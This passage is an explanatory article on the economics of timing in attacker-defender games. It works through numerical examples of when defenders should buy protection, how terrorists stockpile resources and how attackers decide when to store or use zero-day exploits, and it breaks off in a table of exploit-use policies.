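# When to invest in defence and when attackers wait: timing in attacker-defender games under technological progress

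## The timing problem and the tools used to solve it

An attacker-defender game is a mathematical model of conflict in which a defender chooses protections and an attacker chooses whether, when or how hard to attack, each anticipating the other. Economists and operations researchers use such games to study counter-terrorism, military planning and computer security. In a game that lasts several periods, the defender can buy a protection now or wait for a better or cheaper one. The attacker can strike now, or hold off and build up knowledge, resources or tools for a later attack (accumulation). *Technology adoption, accumulation, and competition in multiperiod attacker-defender games* (2013) combines these two choices in one model. Keohane and Zeckhauser, in *The Ecology of Terror Defense*, treat the attacker's capacity as a stock that builds up over time, much as pollution does. Organisations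 whose encryption a future quantum computer could break face similar choices, as do AI companies that must decide when to put safeguards on a model.

Technological progress makes these choices hard, because a defender who expects cheaper or better protection next year has a reason to wait. Businesses delay buying ordinary technology for the same reason. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002), a survey of the economic models and evidence, gives the example of the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steel-making that dates from 1949. The first major American producer to adopt it did so in 1964, and in 1968 only 12.2 per cent of the country's steel capacity used it. Such delays can occur when firms expect the supplier's costs to fall or a better version to arrive. The survey also cites a 1994 study in which Weiss found that uncertainty about further progress discouraged makers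 of printed circuit boards from adopting the technology then available.

A defender that waits stays exposed while the attacker's tools improve, whereas a steelmaker that waits forgoes some profit. But buying early also has a drawback, because protections age. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) models software, equipment and staff skills as assets that lose a fixed share of their value each year. In this model, a firm should add to these assets only until the last dollar's worth saves enough each year to cover both its depreciation and the return the money could earn elsewhere. The rate of ageing need not be fixed when there is an adversary, because a protection's durability, meaning how much of its effect remains against an attacker who has grown stronger, depends on what the attacker has done in the meantime.

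### How much and when

The best-known model in the economics of computer security deals with the older question of how much to spend. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm whose information has vulnerability *v*, the probability that an attempted breach succeeds if the firm adds no security. Spending an amount *z* lowers this probability to *S*(*z*, *v*), and each further dollar lowers it by less. Let *L* be the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability of an attempt. The firm's net gain is then [*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*, and it should spend until one more dollar of security reduces the expected loss by only one dollar. For two broad classes of the function *S*, the best amount never exceeds about 37 per cent of the expected loss *vL*, but it can be higher for other forms of *S*.

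This calculation does not depend on the date. Gordon and Loeb's model has one period, in which all decisions and outcomes occur at the same instant, so, as they note, it leaves out first-mover advantages and the time value of money. They also hold the probability of an attempt fixed. Later work, such as *An Options Approach to Cybersecurity Investment* (Chronopoulos, Panaousis and Grossklags, 2017), examines when to invest. Even if a protection would save more than it costs today, buying it next year may be better.

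### Choosing over several periods

A defender needs a discount factor to compare a purchase today with one next year. The discount factor is the present value of one unit received one period later. If it is 0.9 per year, a loss of 100 next year counts the same as a loss of 90 now. An attacker with the same discount factor gains from delaying a strike by a year only if the extra preparation raises the strike's payoff by more than a ninth.

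The defender also needs a description of the present situation, called the state. The state includes everything that affects the decision and its consequences, such as the price and quality of the protections on sale and what the defender believes about the attacker. Dynamic programming solves a decision over many periods by finding the best choice in each state, given best choices afterwards. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954), the mathematician Richard Bellman motivated the method by the difficulty of the obvious alternative, listing every possible sequence of decisions and picking the best. The list becomes unmanageable with even a moderate number of stages, and the approach is close to impossible when chance is involved. A rule that gives the right decision for whatever state has come about is enough, so nobody needs to work out the whole sequence in advance. The rule comes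 from Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires that, whatever the first decision, the remaining decisions be the best ones for the state it leads to.

For a defender who has not yet bought a protection, the principle gives what economists now call a Bellman equation:

*V*(*s*) = max { *A*(*s*) − *c*(*s*), *β* E[*V*(*s*′) | *s*] }

*V*(*s*) is the value of being in state *s* and making the best choices from then on, compared with never protecting. The price of the protection today is *c*(*s*), and *A*(*s*) is the expected present value of all the losses that buying it today would avoid. The discount factor is *β*, next period's state is *s*′, and E is the average over the states that may follow *s*. The defender's position is worth the larger of the net benefit of investing now and the discounted average value of the position next period. Progress in protections can lower the price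 or raise the avoided losses in *s*′, while poor durability lowers *A*(*s*).

If there is a last period, the calculation starts there. Waiting is then worth nothing, so the defender invests if *A* exceeds *c* and otherwise never does. Once the defender knows the value of each final state, it can solve the period before, and so on back to the present. Backward induction is this procedure applied to a game with a last period. At each step, we find both players' best choices, given how both will choose later. Bellman's paper already includes a game in which two gamblers try to ruin each other, and one maximises the probability that the other minimises.

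A defender who can still buy next year holds a real option, which is the right but not the obligation to invest later. Buying now gives up that option, so its value must be counted on top of the price. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) contains the classic statement of this point for irreversible investments, which is that the rule "invest if benefits exceed costs" does not properly account for the option. The value of waiting is what a decision-maker gains by keeping the option open until more is known or technology improves. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it exactly for two periods: the best result available to someone who can invest now or later, and who will have learned more by then, minus the best result available to someone who must invest now or never. The difference cannot be negative, because the holder of the option is free to invest at once.

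### A protection that can wait a year

Suppose that a protective measure costs 60 and works from the day of purchase. The threat it guards against has a one-half chance of being real, and the defender will find out in a year whether it is. If it is real, the measure avoids losses worth 150 from then on. The discount factor is 0.9, and *D* is the expected loss that buying today would avoid during the first year.

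The solution works backwards from the decision a year from now. At that point, a defender who has waited buys if the threat is real, for a net gain of 150 − 60 = 90, and buys nothing if it is absent. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × ½ × 90 = 40.5 today. Buying now costs 60 for certain and brings *D* plus 0.9 × ½ × 150 = 67.5, so it is worth 7.5 + *D*. Buying now passes the ordinary cost-benefit test even if *D* is zero, but waiting is better unless *D* exceeds 33.

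Waiting saves the defender 33 on the price of protection. A defender who buys now pays 60, while one who waits pays 60 only if the threat turns out to be real, and a year later, which comes to an expected 27 in present terms. Of the 33 saved, 30 comes from not buying protection against an absent threat and 3 from paying later. The 150 doesn't affect this saving because both plans avoid the later losses, so a threat ten times as severe would still give 33. The defender must accept *D* to get the saving, so the value of waiting is 33 − *D*, or zero once *D* passes 33.

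Small changes in the assumptions move the answer a good deal:

| Change to the example | Buying now is worth | Waiting is worth | Buy now if *D* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 + *D* | 40.5 | 33 |
| The price falls to 45 next year | 7.5 + *D* | 47.25 | 39.75 |
| A protection bought now keeps only 80 per cent of its effect after the first year | *D* − 6 | 40.5 | 46.5 |
| The year brings no news about the threat | 7.5 + *D* | 13.5 | 6 |

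Falling prices and ageing both favour delay. Much of the reason to wait is the chance to learn. As the last row shows, a defender who gets no news while waiting gains only by paying later.

Lead time, the time between deciding on a protection and having it work, can favour buying early. If the protection takes a year to install, buying today avoids nothing in the first year, but a defender who waits for the news stays exposed through the second. Buying early is then right if more than about 73 of the 150 would fall in that second year. The decision now depends on the severity of the future threat, which dropped out of the original comparison.

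### When the threat watches the defender

In the example, the chance of one half and the loss *D* are the same whatever the defender does. This suits an earthquake, but attackers can look at the defences first. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that risk estimates built for natural hazards and machinery go wrong for this reason when applied to terrorism. In one of their cases, the odds of success vary from day to day, and an attacker strikes only when the odds reach some level *p*. An attacker who sets *p* high will wait longer and succeed more often. A defender who multiplies the probability of an attack by its chance of success and its consequences cannot estimate those numbers without knowing *p*, which the attacker chooses.

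The worked example changes in the same way. Suppose a real attacker can do 80 of damage to an unprotected defender in the first year. If strikes are random, with a one-quarter chance of one that year, *D* is ½ × ¼ × 80 = 10 and the defender should wait. Now suppose the attacker chooses when to strike, knowing that the defender will learn at the end of the year whether the attacker is real, and will then buy protection. Backward induction starts from that purchase. A strike after it achieves nothing, so the attacker strikes in the first year. *D* rises to ½ × 80 = 40, and a defender who foresees this should buy now.

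The news that the defender waits for may also depend on the attacker. Suppose that the defender can learn of the threat only by suffering an attack, and that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. If a quiet year would persuade the defender that there is no threat, the attacker does better to wait, since 0.9 × 150 = 135 is more than 80. But if all real attackers wait, a quiet year is no evidence of safety, the chance of a real threat is still one half, and the defender should buy protection after all. An attacker who expects that purchase should strike in the first year, which makes a quiet year good evidence of safety again. The game therefore has a solution only if both sides randomise. A real attacker strikes in the first year with probability one third, and the defender buys after a quiet year with probability of about 0.41. Waiting now costs the defender about 67 on average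 in damage and protection, compared with 60 for buying at once and 37 for waiting when strikes came by chance and the news was reliable.

Defenders can also prompt an earlier attack by pursuing the attacker. *The timing of terrorist attacks* (Jensen, 2016) studies small groups and lone individuals who can strike only once, using an optimal stopping model, in which the only decision is when to stop waiting. Stronger efforts to catch these attackers can increase the number of attacks in the short term, because the attackers strike before the police arrive. Jensen's newspaper article *Fighting terrorism may actually increase the risk of terrorist attacks* (2016) applies this result to the Brussels bombings of March 2016, which according to press reports came sooner than planned, after raids on the attackers' safe houses. This single case illustrates the model but does not test it. Belgian police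 also found large stocks of explosives, which suggests that a hurried attack may be smaller, so the effect is not an argument against raids.

*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) shows that when the attacker reacts, the defender's best spending is generally substantially higher than in Gordon and Loeb's one-sided model. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues showed in *Nature plays with dice* (2009) that the best way to divide a budget among several sites also depends on whether the risk comes from chance or from a strategic attacker.

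In the timing problem, the model's state must therefore describe the attacker's strength as well as the defender's protections. The model must also specify who moves first and what each side can observe. For example, in *The timing and deterrence of terrorist attacks due to exogenous dynamics* (Hausken and Zhuang, 2012), the defender moves first and the attacker second, and they repeat this pair of moves over a set number of periods while costs on both sides change.

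## A game of buying protection and building attack strength

When an attacker can build up strength, the best time to buy protection depends on when the attacker will strike, which depends on what the defender buys. *Technology adoption, accumulation, and competition in multiperiod attacker-defender games* models this as a sequential game with uncertainty, in which the defender's investments and the attacker's accumulation both change the chance that a later attack succeeds. For example, an attacker can accumulate zero-day exploits, which use software flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about.

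A Bellman equation for the defender alone is not enough here, because the attacker has one too. In the simplest case the attacker has a single strike. Let *x* be the protection in place in period *t* and *y* the attacker's strength. The strike succeeds with probability *p*(*x*, *y*) and is then worth *G* to the attacker. The attacker's position is worth

*W*ₜ(*x*, *y*) = max { *p*(*x*, *y*)*G*, *β* *W*ₜ₊₁(*x*′, *y*′) }

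where *β* is the discount factor, *y*′ is the greater strength that the attacker will have after accumulating, and *x*′ is the protection that the defender will have by then. In the last period the second term is zero. The defender, for its part, considers each protection it could buy and works out how the attacker would respond. To the price it adds the expected loss from an immediate strike, if the attacker would strike, or the discounted cost of carrying on, if the attacker would accumulate. It then picks the cheapest plan. The attacker has to predict *x*′, so neither side can solve its own problem without solving the other's.

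Backward induction can do this in principle, but the number of states grows quickly. Ten protections that a defender either owns or lacks allow 1,024 combinations. With ten levels of attacker strength, there are 10,240 states, not counting prices or beliefs. Because dynamic games like this are generally hard to solve, *Technology adoption, accumulation, and competition in multiperiod attacker-defender games* solves them with a simple modified form of dynamic programming. It studies how the parameters affect each player's best behaviour and compares simple rules of thumb for each player with the optimal solution. Players who ignore the best timing of adoption and accumulation can suffer "gross inefficiencies".

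### A purchase that only postpones the strike

An invented example illustrates how a sensible-looking rule can go wrong. The game has two periods, a year apart. The attacker has one strike, which is worth 100 to the attacker if it succeeds and costs the defender 100. In each period the defender moves first, and the attacker sees whether the defender has protection. Protection costs 15 in the first period and 8 in the second, and a defender who buys it in the first period still has it in the second. Both sides have a discount factor of 0.9. An attacker who does not strike in the first period accumulates, and so has a better chance of success in the second:

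| Chance that the strike succeeds | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attacker, first period | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Attacker who has accumulated, second period | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The solution starts from the second period. If the attacker still has its strike and the defender has no protection, the defender will spend 8 on protection because this lowers the expected loss from 70 to 40. The attacker can foresee that it will meet protection in the second period whatever happens in the first, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.4 × 100 = 36 to the attacker.

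In the first period, striking an unprotected defender is worth 40 to the attacker, while waiting to build attack strength is worth 36 in present value. The attacker therefore strikes at once, and the defender's expected loss is 40. If the defender has bought protection, an immediate strike is worth only 20, so the attacker builds strength instead. The defender then pays 15 for protection and still faces a later loss with a present value of 36. The total of 51 is more than the 40 it would lose without protection, so it should not buy early.

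The strike succeeds with probability 0.4 under both plans. The defender spends 15 and gains only a year's delay, which is worth 4 (40 minus 36). Early protection would therefore not be worth buying at any price above 4.

A defender who assumes that the attacker will strike this year compares 15 + 20 = 35 with 40 and buys, expecting to save 5, but ends up paying 11 more than it would have without the purchase. Any attacker with a discount factor above one half would respond to early protection by waiting, so the mistake does not depend on an unusually patient attacker. Hausken (2008), in *Whether to attack a terrorist's resource stock today or tomorrow*, recounts a similar suggestion by Enders and Sandler that terrorists may accumulate resources while defence spending is high and wait for it to fall.

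The attacker strikes early when the defender is unprotected because it expects the defender to buy protection in the second period. If protection were on sale only in the first period, an attacker who waited would still face an unprotected defender, and waiting would be worth 0.9 × 70 = 63. The defender would then do better to buy early, at a cost of 51. The chance to buy later saves the defender 11, even though it never makes the later purchase, because the attacker has used its one strike by then. This real option has value because it changes when the attacker strikes, whereas for a firm that faces only random losses, a real option has value because the firm may exercise it.

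This also means that the falling price is not what makes early adoption wrong. The defender would pay up to 30 for protection in the second period, so the attacker would strike early even if the price had risen to 25. But the attacker must expect the defender to buy. If the defender has run out of money or is known for putting off such purchases, the attacker has a reason to build attack strength, and by waiting the defender loses 63 instead of 40.

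### How much durability is enough

The result turns on the protection's durability. Suppose that accumulation gains the attacker nothing against protection, so that even the stronger attacker succeeds with probability 0.2 instead of 0.4. If the defender buys early, the attacker can get 20 by striking at once and only 18 by waiting. It strikes at once, the defender's total cost is 35, and early adoption is right. Other values give the following costs:

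| Stronger attacker's chance against protection | Attacker's response to early protection | Cost of buying early | Cost of not buying early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Strikes at once | 35 | 40 |
| 0.25 | Waits | 37.5 | 40 |
| 0.35 | Waits | 46.5 | 40 |
| 0.40 | Waits | 51 | 40 |
| 0.50 | Waits | 60 | 52.2 |

Buying the protection early is worthwhile only if it cuts the stronger attacker's chance of success from 0.7 to below about 0.28, a reduction of at least 60 per cent. The protection halves a fresh attacker's chance, from 0.4 to 0.2, but halving the stronger attacker's chance, to 0.35, would not be enough. It must therefore reduce a strong attacker's chance by a larger proportion than a weak one's.

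Some protections come close to this. If a company deletes old customer records, a strong attacker is no more likely to steal them than a weak one. A filter that recognises known attack tools is different, because an attacker can spend the year building tools that the filter does not recognise.

In the table's last row, protection is so weak against a stronger attacker that the attacker accumulates even if the defender buys early. The defender therefore needs protection only in the second period. Buying early costs 15 now, while waiting costs 8 a year later, which has a present value of 7.2. This is the usual argument for waiting for a lower price, and the falling price matters only in this row.

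The example treats the stronger attacker's chance of success as fixed, but in reality it depends on how much effort the attacker puts into defeating that particular protection. Golany, Kress and colleagues (2011) model a race in which each of two opponents develops technology to damage or neutralise the other's. They contrast this with commercial research races, where firms compete for market share. A firm that wins a patent can keep its advantage for years, whereas a defender's advantage lasts only until the opponent finds a way to counter it.

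Keller (2017), in *Optimizing technology R&D and adoption with adaptive adversaries*, adds that adversaries can take over or misuse even tightly regulated technology. Keller uses a Markov game, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the players' current actions. Research results, conflicts and outside events all arrive at random. Keller applies the model to cyber operations, where technology becomes obsolete quickly, and to research on influenza viruses that could serve both medicine and weapons. In the two-period example, the defender's purchase can only lower the attacker's chances. If the attacker could copy what the defender develops, early adoption could also help the attacker build strength faster.

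### When a terrorist stockpiles

The attacker in the example has one strike, so it loses only time by waiting, but a terrorist group that receives new resources every year gives up more. *Defending against a terrorist who accumulates resources* (2011) studies a two-period game in which the terrorist decides whether to carry attack resources over from the first period to the second. The terrorist does so when the stockpile grows fast, when the terrorist cares a good deal about the future, or when few new resources are expected in the second period, since the stockpile then makes up most of what the terrorist will have.

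The terrorist also stockpiles only if its first-period resource, the value the government puts on its asset, and both sides' unit costs of attack and defence are neither very low nor very high. A plausible reason is that a very weak terrorist cannot attack profitably in either period, while a very strong one has no need to wait. If so, the strongest groups are not necessarily the most likely to be stockpiling.

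In the same model, the government always prefers the terrorist to be able to stockpile. The terrorist prefers not to have this option when the growth of the stockpile and the second-period resource are moderate. It prefers to have it only in the less common case where the stockpile grows very fast and the second-period resource is very small. An extra option can hurt the player who has it because the other side adjusts to it in advance.

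The two-period example with one strike gives the opposite answer. If the attacker could not accumulate, its chances in the second period would be the same as in the first. The defender would buy protection early, the attacker would strike at once, and the defender's cost would be 35. Accumulation raises that cost to 40 and the attacker's expected payoff from 20 to 40. The answers probably differ because a terrorist who carries resources over has less to attack with in the first period, which benefits the government, while an attacker with a single strike gives up no attack by waiting. Defenders should therefore worry more about accumulation when the attacker is preparing one large strike than when it is saving part of a regular income.

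Hausken and Zhuang (2011), in *Defending against a stockpiling terrorist*, extend the problem to many periods. Both sides can now fight on two fronts. The government defends an asset and attacks the terrorist's resources, and the terrorist defends its resources and attacks the asset. Four outcomes are possible:

- The government only attacks, and this deters the terrorist.
- Both sides defend and attack.
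- The government only defends, and the terrorist only attacks.
- The government does nothing, and the terrorist attacks.

The terrorist spreads its resources over the periods in a geometric series, so each period's amount is a fixed multiple of the one before. A single stockpiling parameter determines whether the terrorist concentrates its resources in early periods, concentrates them in late periods or spreads them evenly.

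The best pattern depends on how much the terrorist has. If it has few resources, the government can deter it in every period. If it has extremely large resources, it spreads them evenly, although the government would prefer a single attack. Hausken and Zhuang find that a terrorist between these extremes concentrates its resources in early or late periods and accepts being deterred in the others. The less it cares about the future, the more it attacks early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a terrorist has 100 units for five periods and that the government can deter any attack of less than 25. An even split gives 20 per period, so the terrorist never attacks. If each period's amount is half of the one before, the amounts are about 52, 26, 13, 6 and 3, and the terrorist can attack in the first two periods. If each amount is double the one before, it can attack in the last two.

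Here too, a run of quiet periods does not prove that the defender is safe, because the terrorist may be saving most of its resources for the end.

An attack can also change the timing of the next one, because governments often find more money for defence afterwards. *Governments' and terrorists' defense and attack in a T-period game* (2011) models this effect. In each period, the government moves first and divides its resources between defending its asset and attacking the terrorist's resources. If the terrorist has few resources, the government attacks them enough to deter the terrorist and spends nothing on defence. If the terrorist has many, both sides defend and attack. After an attack, the government may receive new funds and use them to deter the terrorist for some periods. The resulting lull comes from the government's budget and is weak evidence of what the terrorist intends.

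Both players in this model consider only the current period, so the terrorist ignores the extra money that its attack will bring the government. Because even a small attack might trigger this funding, a terrorist who looked ahead would have a reason to skip small attacks and save for a large one. The model may therefore understate how much post-attack funding encourages stockpiling.

### Attacking the stockpile

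Instead of buying protection, a defender can try to destroy the attacker's resources before they grow. *The Ecology of Terror Defense* recommends reducing both the attacker's existing capacity and the flow of new capacity. Its best policy combines continuous reduction with an occasional clean-up, but Hausken points out that the analysis does not include an opponent who reacts.

Hausken's model concerns a government that can attack a terrorist's growing resources today, tomorrow or in both periods. Its motivating example is the war between Israel and Hezbollah. Israel withdrew from Lebanon in 2000, watched Hezbollah's military build-up for six years, and attacked in July 2006 after Hezbollah captured two Israeli soldiers.

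In each of the two periods, both sides choose their efforts at the same time. If the terrorist puts effort *T* into protecting its resources and the government puts effort *t* into destroying them, a share *T*/(*T* + *t*) of the resources survives. The resources that survive the first period grow by a factor *a* before the second. The terrorist maximises the surviving resources minus the cost of its effort, and the government minimises the surviving resources plus the cost of its own effort.

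If a unit of effort costs both sides the same, each side spends a quarter of the resources' current value in the second period, and half of the resources survive. The terrorist gains a net quarter of that value. The government loses three quarters, which is the half it failed to destroy plus the quarter it spent. Each unit of resources that survives the first period is therefore worth 1 + *Δa*/4 to the terrorist and imposes a loss of 1 + 3*δa*/4 on the government, where *Δ* and *δ* are their discount factors. If these are equal, growth raises the government's stake three times as fast as the terrorist's, so the government attacks harder in the first period when it expects fast growth.

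For example, suppose the resources are worth 100 at the start and both discount factors are 0.9. If the resources were going to disappear after the first period, each side would spend 25 on the first-period fight and half of them would survive. If they are going to triple, the government spends about 69 and the terrorist about 38, and only 36 of the 100 survives. The terrorist then makes a loss of nearly 3 in the first period, which it accepts for the sake of its payoff in the second.

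A terrorist that cannot finance such a loss gives up, and the government eliminates the terrorist's resources in the first period. With equal costs, this happens when *a*√(*Δδ*) is greater than 4/√3, or about 2.31. If both discount factors are 0.9, the resources would have to grow by a factor of more than 2.57 if left alone. When costs differ, elimination in the first period requires the government's cost relative to the terrorist's to fall within a certain range. The government is strong enough to leave part of the job until later if its relative cost is below that range, and too weak to eliminate the resources at all if its relative cost is above it.

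So fast growth, which gives an attacker a reason to wait, also gives a defender a reason to act early. That reason is probably weaker than the model implies, because the model counts only the government's own effort against acting. Hausken mentions that Hezbollah had mixed its forces among some 300,000 civilians, but the model leaves out harm to them. The government also has to know how fast the resources will grow, and a mistaken forecast could lead it to start a fight that was not worth having.

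### Short-sighted and long-sighted defenders

The defender who expected an immediate strike in the two-period example was short-sighted and bought too early, but short-sighted defenders can also buy too little. *Modeling cumulative defensive resource allocation against a strategic attacker* (2018) covers games with several periods and several targets. In each period, the defender divides a limited budget among the targets, and the attacker chooses the probability of attacking each one. The paper covers four cases, in which the defender is either short-sighted or long-sighted and its defences either do or do not carry over to later periods. When more defence carries over, the defender may spend less from the second period onwards on targets it already defends, and may defend more targets.

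Suppose that a target needs 10 units of defence each year and that 80 per cent of the defence lasts into the next year. In the second year the defender has to buy only 2 more units, which leaves 8 for other targets. If prices are steady and the discount factor is 0.9, this saving is worth 7.2 units in the first year. A long-sighted defender who plans to keep protecting the target therefore treats the first purchase as costing 2.8 units, while a short-sighted one treats it as costing 10 and may decide against it.

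If the periods were not linked, each year would be a separate problem, and defenders with and without foresight would solve it in the same way. Carryover of protection from one year to the next favours buying early, while the attacker's accumulation of strength can favour buying late. A defender who starts looking ahead may therefore buy earlier or later, depending on whether its protection lasts longer than the attacker needs to prepare.

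The 2018 work also looked for evidence that defence spending lowers an attack's chance of success. It combined records from the Global Terrorism Database with data on American grants to urban areas for the fiscal years 2004 to 2012. It found mixed effects, which it attributes to the scarcity of terrorism data. The lack of good evidence is a weakness of the whole family of models, because they all need a function that turns spending into a chance of success. Nobody has measured well a fall such as the one from 0.4 to 0.2, let alone how much of it would remain against a stronger attacker.

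### Uncertain strengths, other attackers and hidden defences

*A review of attacker-defender games* (2024), which covers 127 journal articles published over 15 years, found that most assume players are perfectly rational and risk-neutral and have complete information. Researchers who relax these assumptions have to make new ones about how to represent uncertainty, and their models can become too hard to solve. The two-period example is small enough to show the effect of dropping some of the standard assumptions.

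Suppose a stronger attacker would beat the protection with probability either 0.4 or 0.2, and only the attacker knows which. Not buying early costs the defender 40 either way, because the attacker strikes an unprotected defender at once. Buying early costs 51 if the probability is 0.4 and 35 if it is 0.2. The defender should therefore buy early only if it is at least about 69 per cent sure that the probability is 0.2. A defender who is 60 per cent sure should still wait, because buying early would add 11 to its costs if the probability is 0.4 and save only 5 if it is 0.2.

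Attackers may also be less calculating than the example assumes. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, criticise earlier models for assuming a fully strategic terrorist and allow for attackers who are only partly strategic. In the example, a protected defender loses 35 to an attacker who always strikes in the first period, whatever it sees. So even if the protection is not durable, early adoption is right when the chance of facing such an attacker is above 69 per cent. Assuming an immediate strike is a good rule against impulsive attackers but not against patient ones.

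Early protection can become worth buying when there are several attackers, since one purchase may protect against all of them. Suppose each attacker has its own strike, which can do 100 of damage. Early protection delays each patient attacker's strike, which lowers the expected loss from that attacker from 40 to 36. With four patient attackers, the saving is 16, just more than the price of 15. Early protection is also worth buying against one patient and one impulsive attacker, because spending and expected losses then total 71 with early purchase and 80 without it. An organisation with many enemies can therefore leave itself open to the others if it bases its calculation on only the most dangerous one.

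Attackers may also compete for the same prize, such as a secret that loses its value once published, which makes waiting risky. In the example, an attacker facing a protected defender would strike at once if it thought a rival had more than a 44 per cent chance of taking the prize during the year. Such competition makes early protection more useful because fewer attackers will wait until they are strong enough to overcome it.

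Attitudes to risk matter less than one might expect. *On the adoption of new technology to enhance counterterrorism measures* argues that the adoption of such technology has received little attention, although it is common in practice, as with baggage scanners at airports. The paper includes risk preferences in its game about adoption. In the two-period example, fear of a large loss adds little to the case for buying protection early, because early protection leaves the chance of losing 100 at 0.4 and only delays the loss by a year. If the protection is durable, early adoption halves the chance of the loss, and a cautious defender has even more reason to buy than one who simply minimises average cost.

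The solution depends on whether the attacker can see the defences. If a defender bought protection in secret and the attacker believed it to be unprotected, the attacker would strike immediately, with only a 0.2 chance of success. The defender's total cost would be 35, compared with the 40 it can achieve in the open. But an attacker who knows that defenders are tempted to do this will not assume that a target is unprotected because it looks that way. If the attacker cannot see the first-period purchase, both sides have to randomise. The defender buys early with probability 0.2, the attacker strikes at once with probability of about 0.61, and the defender's average cost is 41.25. The defender is slightly worse off than in the open, where an attacker who sees an unprotected target is sure to strike at once, while the attacker is still weak. The attacker also does worse under secrecy, getting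 36 instead of 40. Partial secrecy and false signals are harder to analyse. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2009) study them over several periods in a signalling game, where one side knows something that the other can only infer from what it observes.

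## Stockpiling and using secret software flaws

An attacker who finds a secret flaw in software must decide whether to use an exploit for it now or stockpile it, and later when to use each stored exploit. The general models of accumulation treat these decisions as a single choice between striking and growing stronger. Exploits need separate treatment because anyone who finds and repairs the same flaw makes the stored exploit useless, usually without knowing that the attacker had it.

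Hall and Rowe (2018), in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, distinguish single-use weapons from perishable ones. A single-use weapon stops working after its first use, because the victim finds and fixes the flaw. A perishable weapon becomes less effective over time even if nobody uses it. Exploits are perishable, but many are not single-use, because victims are slow to install fixes. For example, the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, put 600,000 websites at risk in April 2014. Two months after the fix came out, only half of them had installed it.

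### Whether to build a stock

*A Two-Period Game Theoretic Model of Zero-Day Attacks with Stockpiling* (Hausken and Welburn, 2020) models an attacker who makes exploits over two periods. In the first, the attacker divides a budget between exploits to use immediately and exploits to stockpile. In the second, it makes new exploits and uses them together with any it stockpiled. In each period, the defender chooses how much to spend on defence at the same time as the attacker chooses its effort.

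A contest success function turns the two efforts into a result. If the attacker puts in effort *Z* and the defender *D*, the attacker's success is

*p* = *Z*ᵛ / (*Z*ᵛ + *D*ᵛ)

This is either the attacker's chance of winning the asset or the share of it that the attacker gets. The exponent *v* is the intensity of the contest. If the attacker puts in twice as much effort as the defender, its chance or share is one half when *v* is 0, two thirds when *v* is 1 and four fifths when *v* is 2.

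In the second period, *Z* is the number of fresh exploits plus the number of stored ones multiplied by an appreciation factor. The factor is above 1 if stored exploits have become more useful, and below 1 if some have leaked or defenders have learned to cope with them. (Stored copies of encrypted data are a different kind of stock, because no later repair can spoil them.)

The attacker should stockpile only if

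cost of an exploit today ≤ discount factor × appreciation factor × cost of an exploit next period

A stored exploit saves the attacker from making a fresh one later. Suppose an exploit costs $100,000 today, the discount factor is 0.9 and the appreciation factor is 0.8. Each stored exploit then replaces 0.8 of a fresh one, and each dollar saved next period is worth $0.90 today. Storing is worthwhile only if a fresh exploit will cost at least $139,000 next period. If the attacker instead expects the cost to halve, a stored exploit would have to become more than 2.2 times as useful to justify making it early. The rule does not depend directly on the defender's strength, because stored and fresh exploits face the same defences.

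In Hausken and Welburn's baseline case, all unit costs, factors and intensities equal 1, the asset is worth 2 to each side and the attacker has a first-period budget of 1. Each side spends 0.875 in the first period and 0.25 in the second, and the attacker stores nothing. If the appreciation factor rises just above 1, the attacker stores the 0.125 left in its budget and halves its second-period production of new exploits. The defender is no worse off until the factor passes 2, because the stock only replaces exploits the attacker would have made anyway.

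An attacker that satisfies the rule may still store nothing. If the unit cost is between 0.74 and 0.94 today and 1 in the next period, the attacker does best to spend its whole budget on immediate attacks. If today's cost is below 0.74, it has money left to build a stock, and below 0.63 the stock is large enough that the defender does not defend in the second period.

The rule assumes that an attacker can always make more exploits next period at a known price. Spyware companies cannot rely on that, because their customers expect uninterrupted access. According to the Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching*, the spyware vendor NSO Group reportedly kept several zero-day exploits and moved from one to the next as companies repaired their software. Replacing an exploit at short notice may cost such a firm so much that keeping a stock is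 worthwhile, even if exploits in general are getting cheaper.

### When to use an exploit

In Hausken and Welburn's model, the attacker uses its entire stock in the second period. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, ask when an attacker should use an exploit it already has. The stakes, or what the attacker can gain by using the exploit, change from year to year. The attacker knows this year's stakes and how likely each level is in future years, but not when a particular level will occur.

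The exploit's stealth, *S*, is the probability that it will still be usable next period if the attacker uses it now. Its persistence, *P*, is the probability that it will still be usable next period if the attacker waits. Both also depend on the target, since a vigilant victim reduces stealth and one that installs updates promptly reduces persistence.

The attacker's policy is a threshold of stakes, *T*: it uses the exploit whenever the stakes are at least *T*. Let *q* be the chance of that in any year, *G* the average gain when it happens, and *β* the discount factor. An attacker who uses the exploit gains *G* now and still has it next year with probability *S*. One who holds back gains nothing now and still has it with probability *P*. The value *V* of owning the exploit is therefore

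*V* = *q*(*G* + *βSV*) + (1 − *q*)*βPV*

Collecting the terms in *V* gives

*V* = *qG* / [1 − *βP* + *qβ*(*P* − *S*)]

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die. Each year's stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, persistence of 0.8 and stealth of 0.4, the possible policies compare as follows:

| Lowest stakes at which the attacker uses the exploit | Chance of use in a year | Average gain per use | Value of the exploit |
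|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 5.47 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 4 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 4.5 | 5.77 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 5 | 5.43 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 5.5 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 6 | 2.94 |

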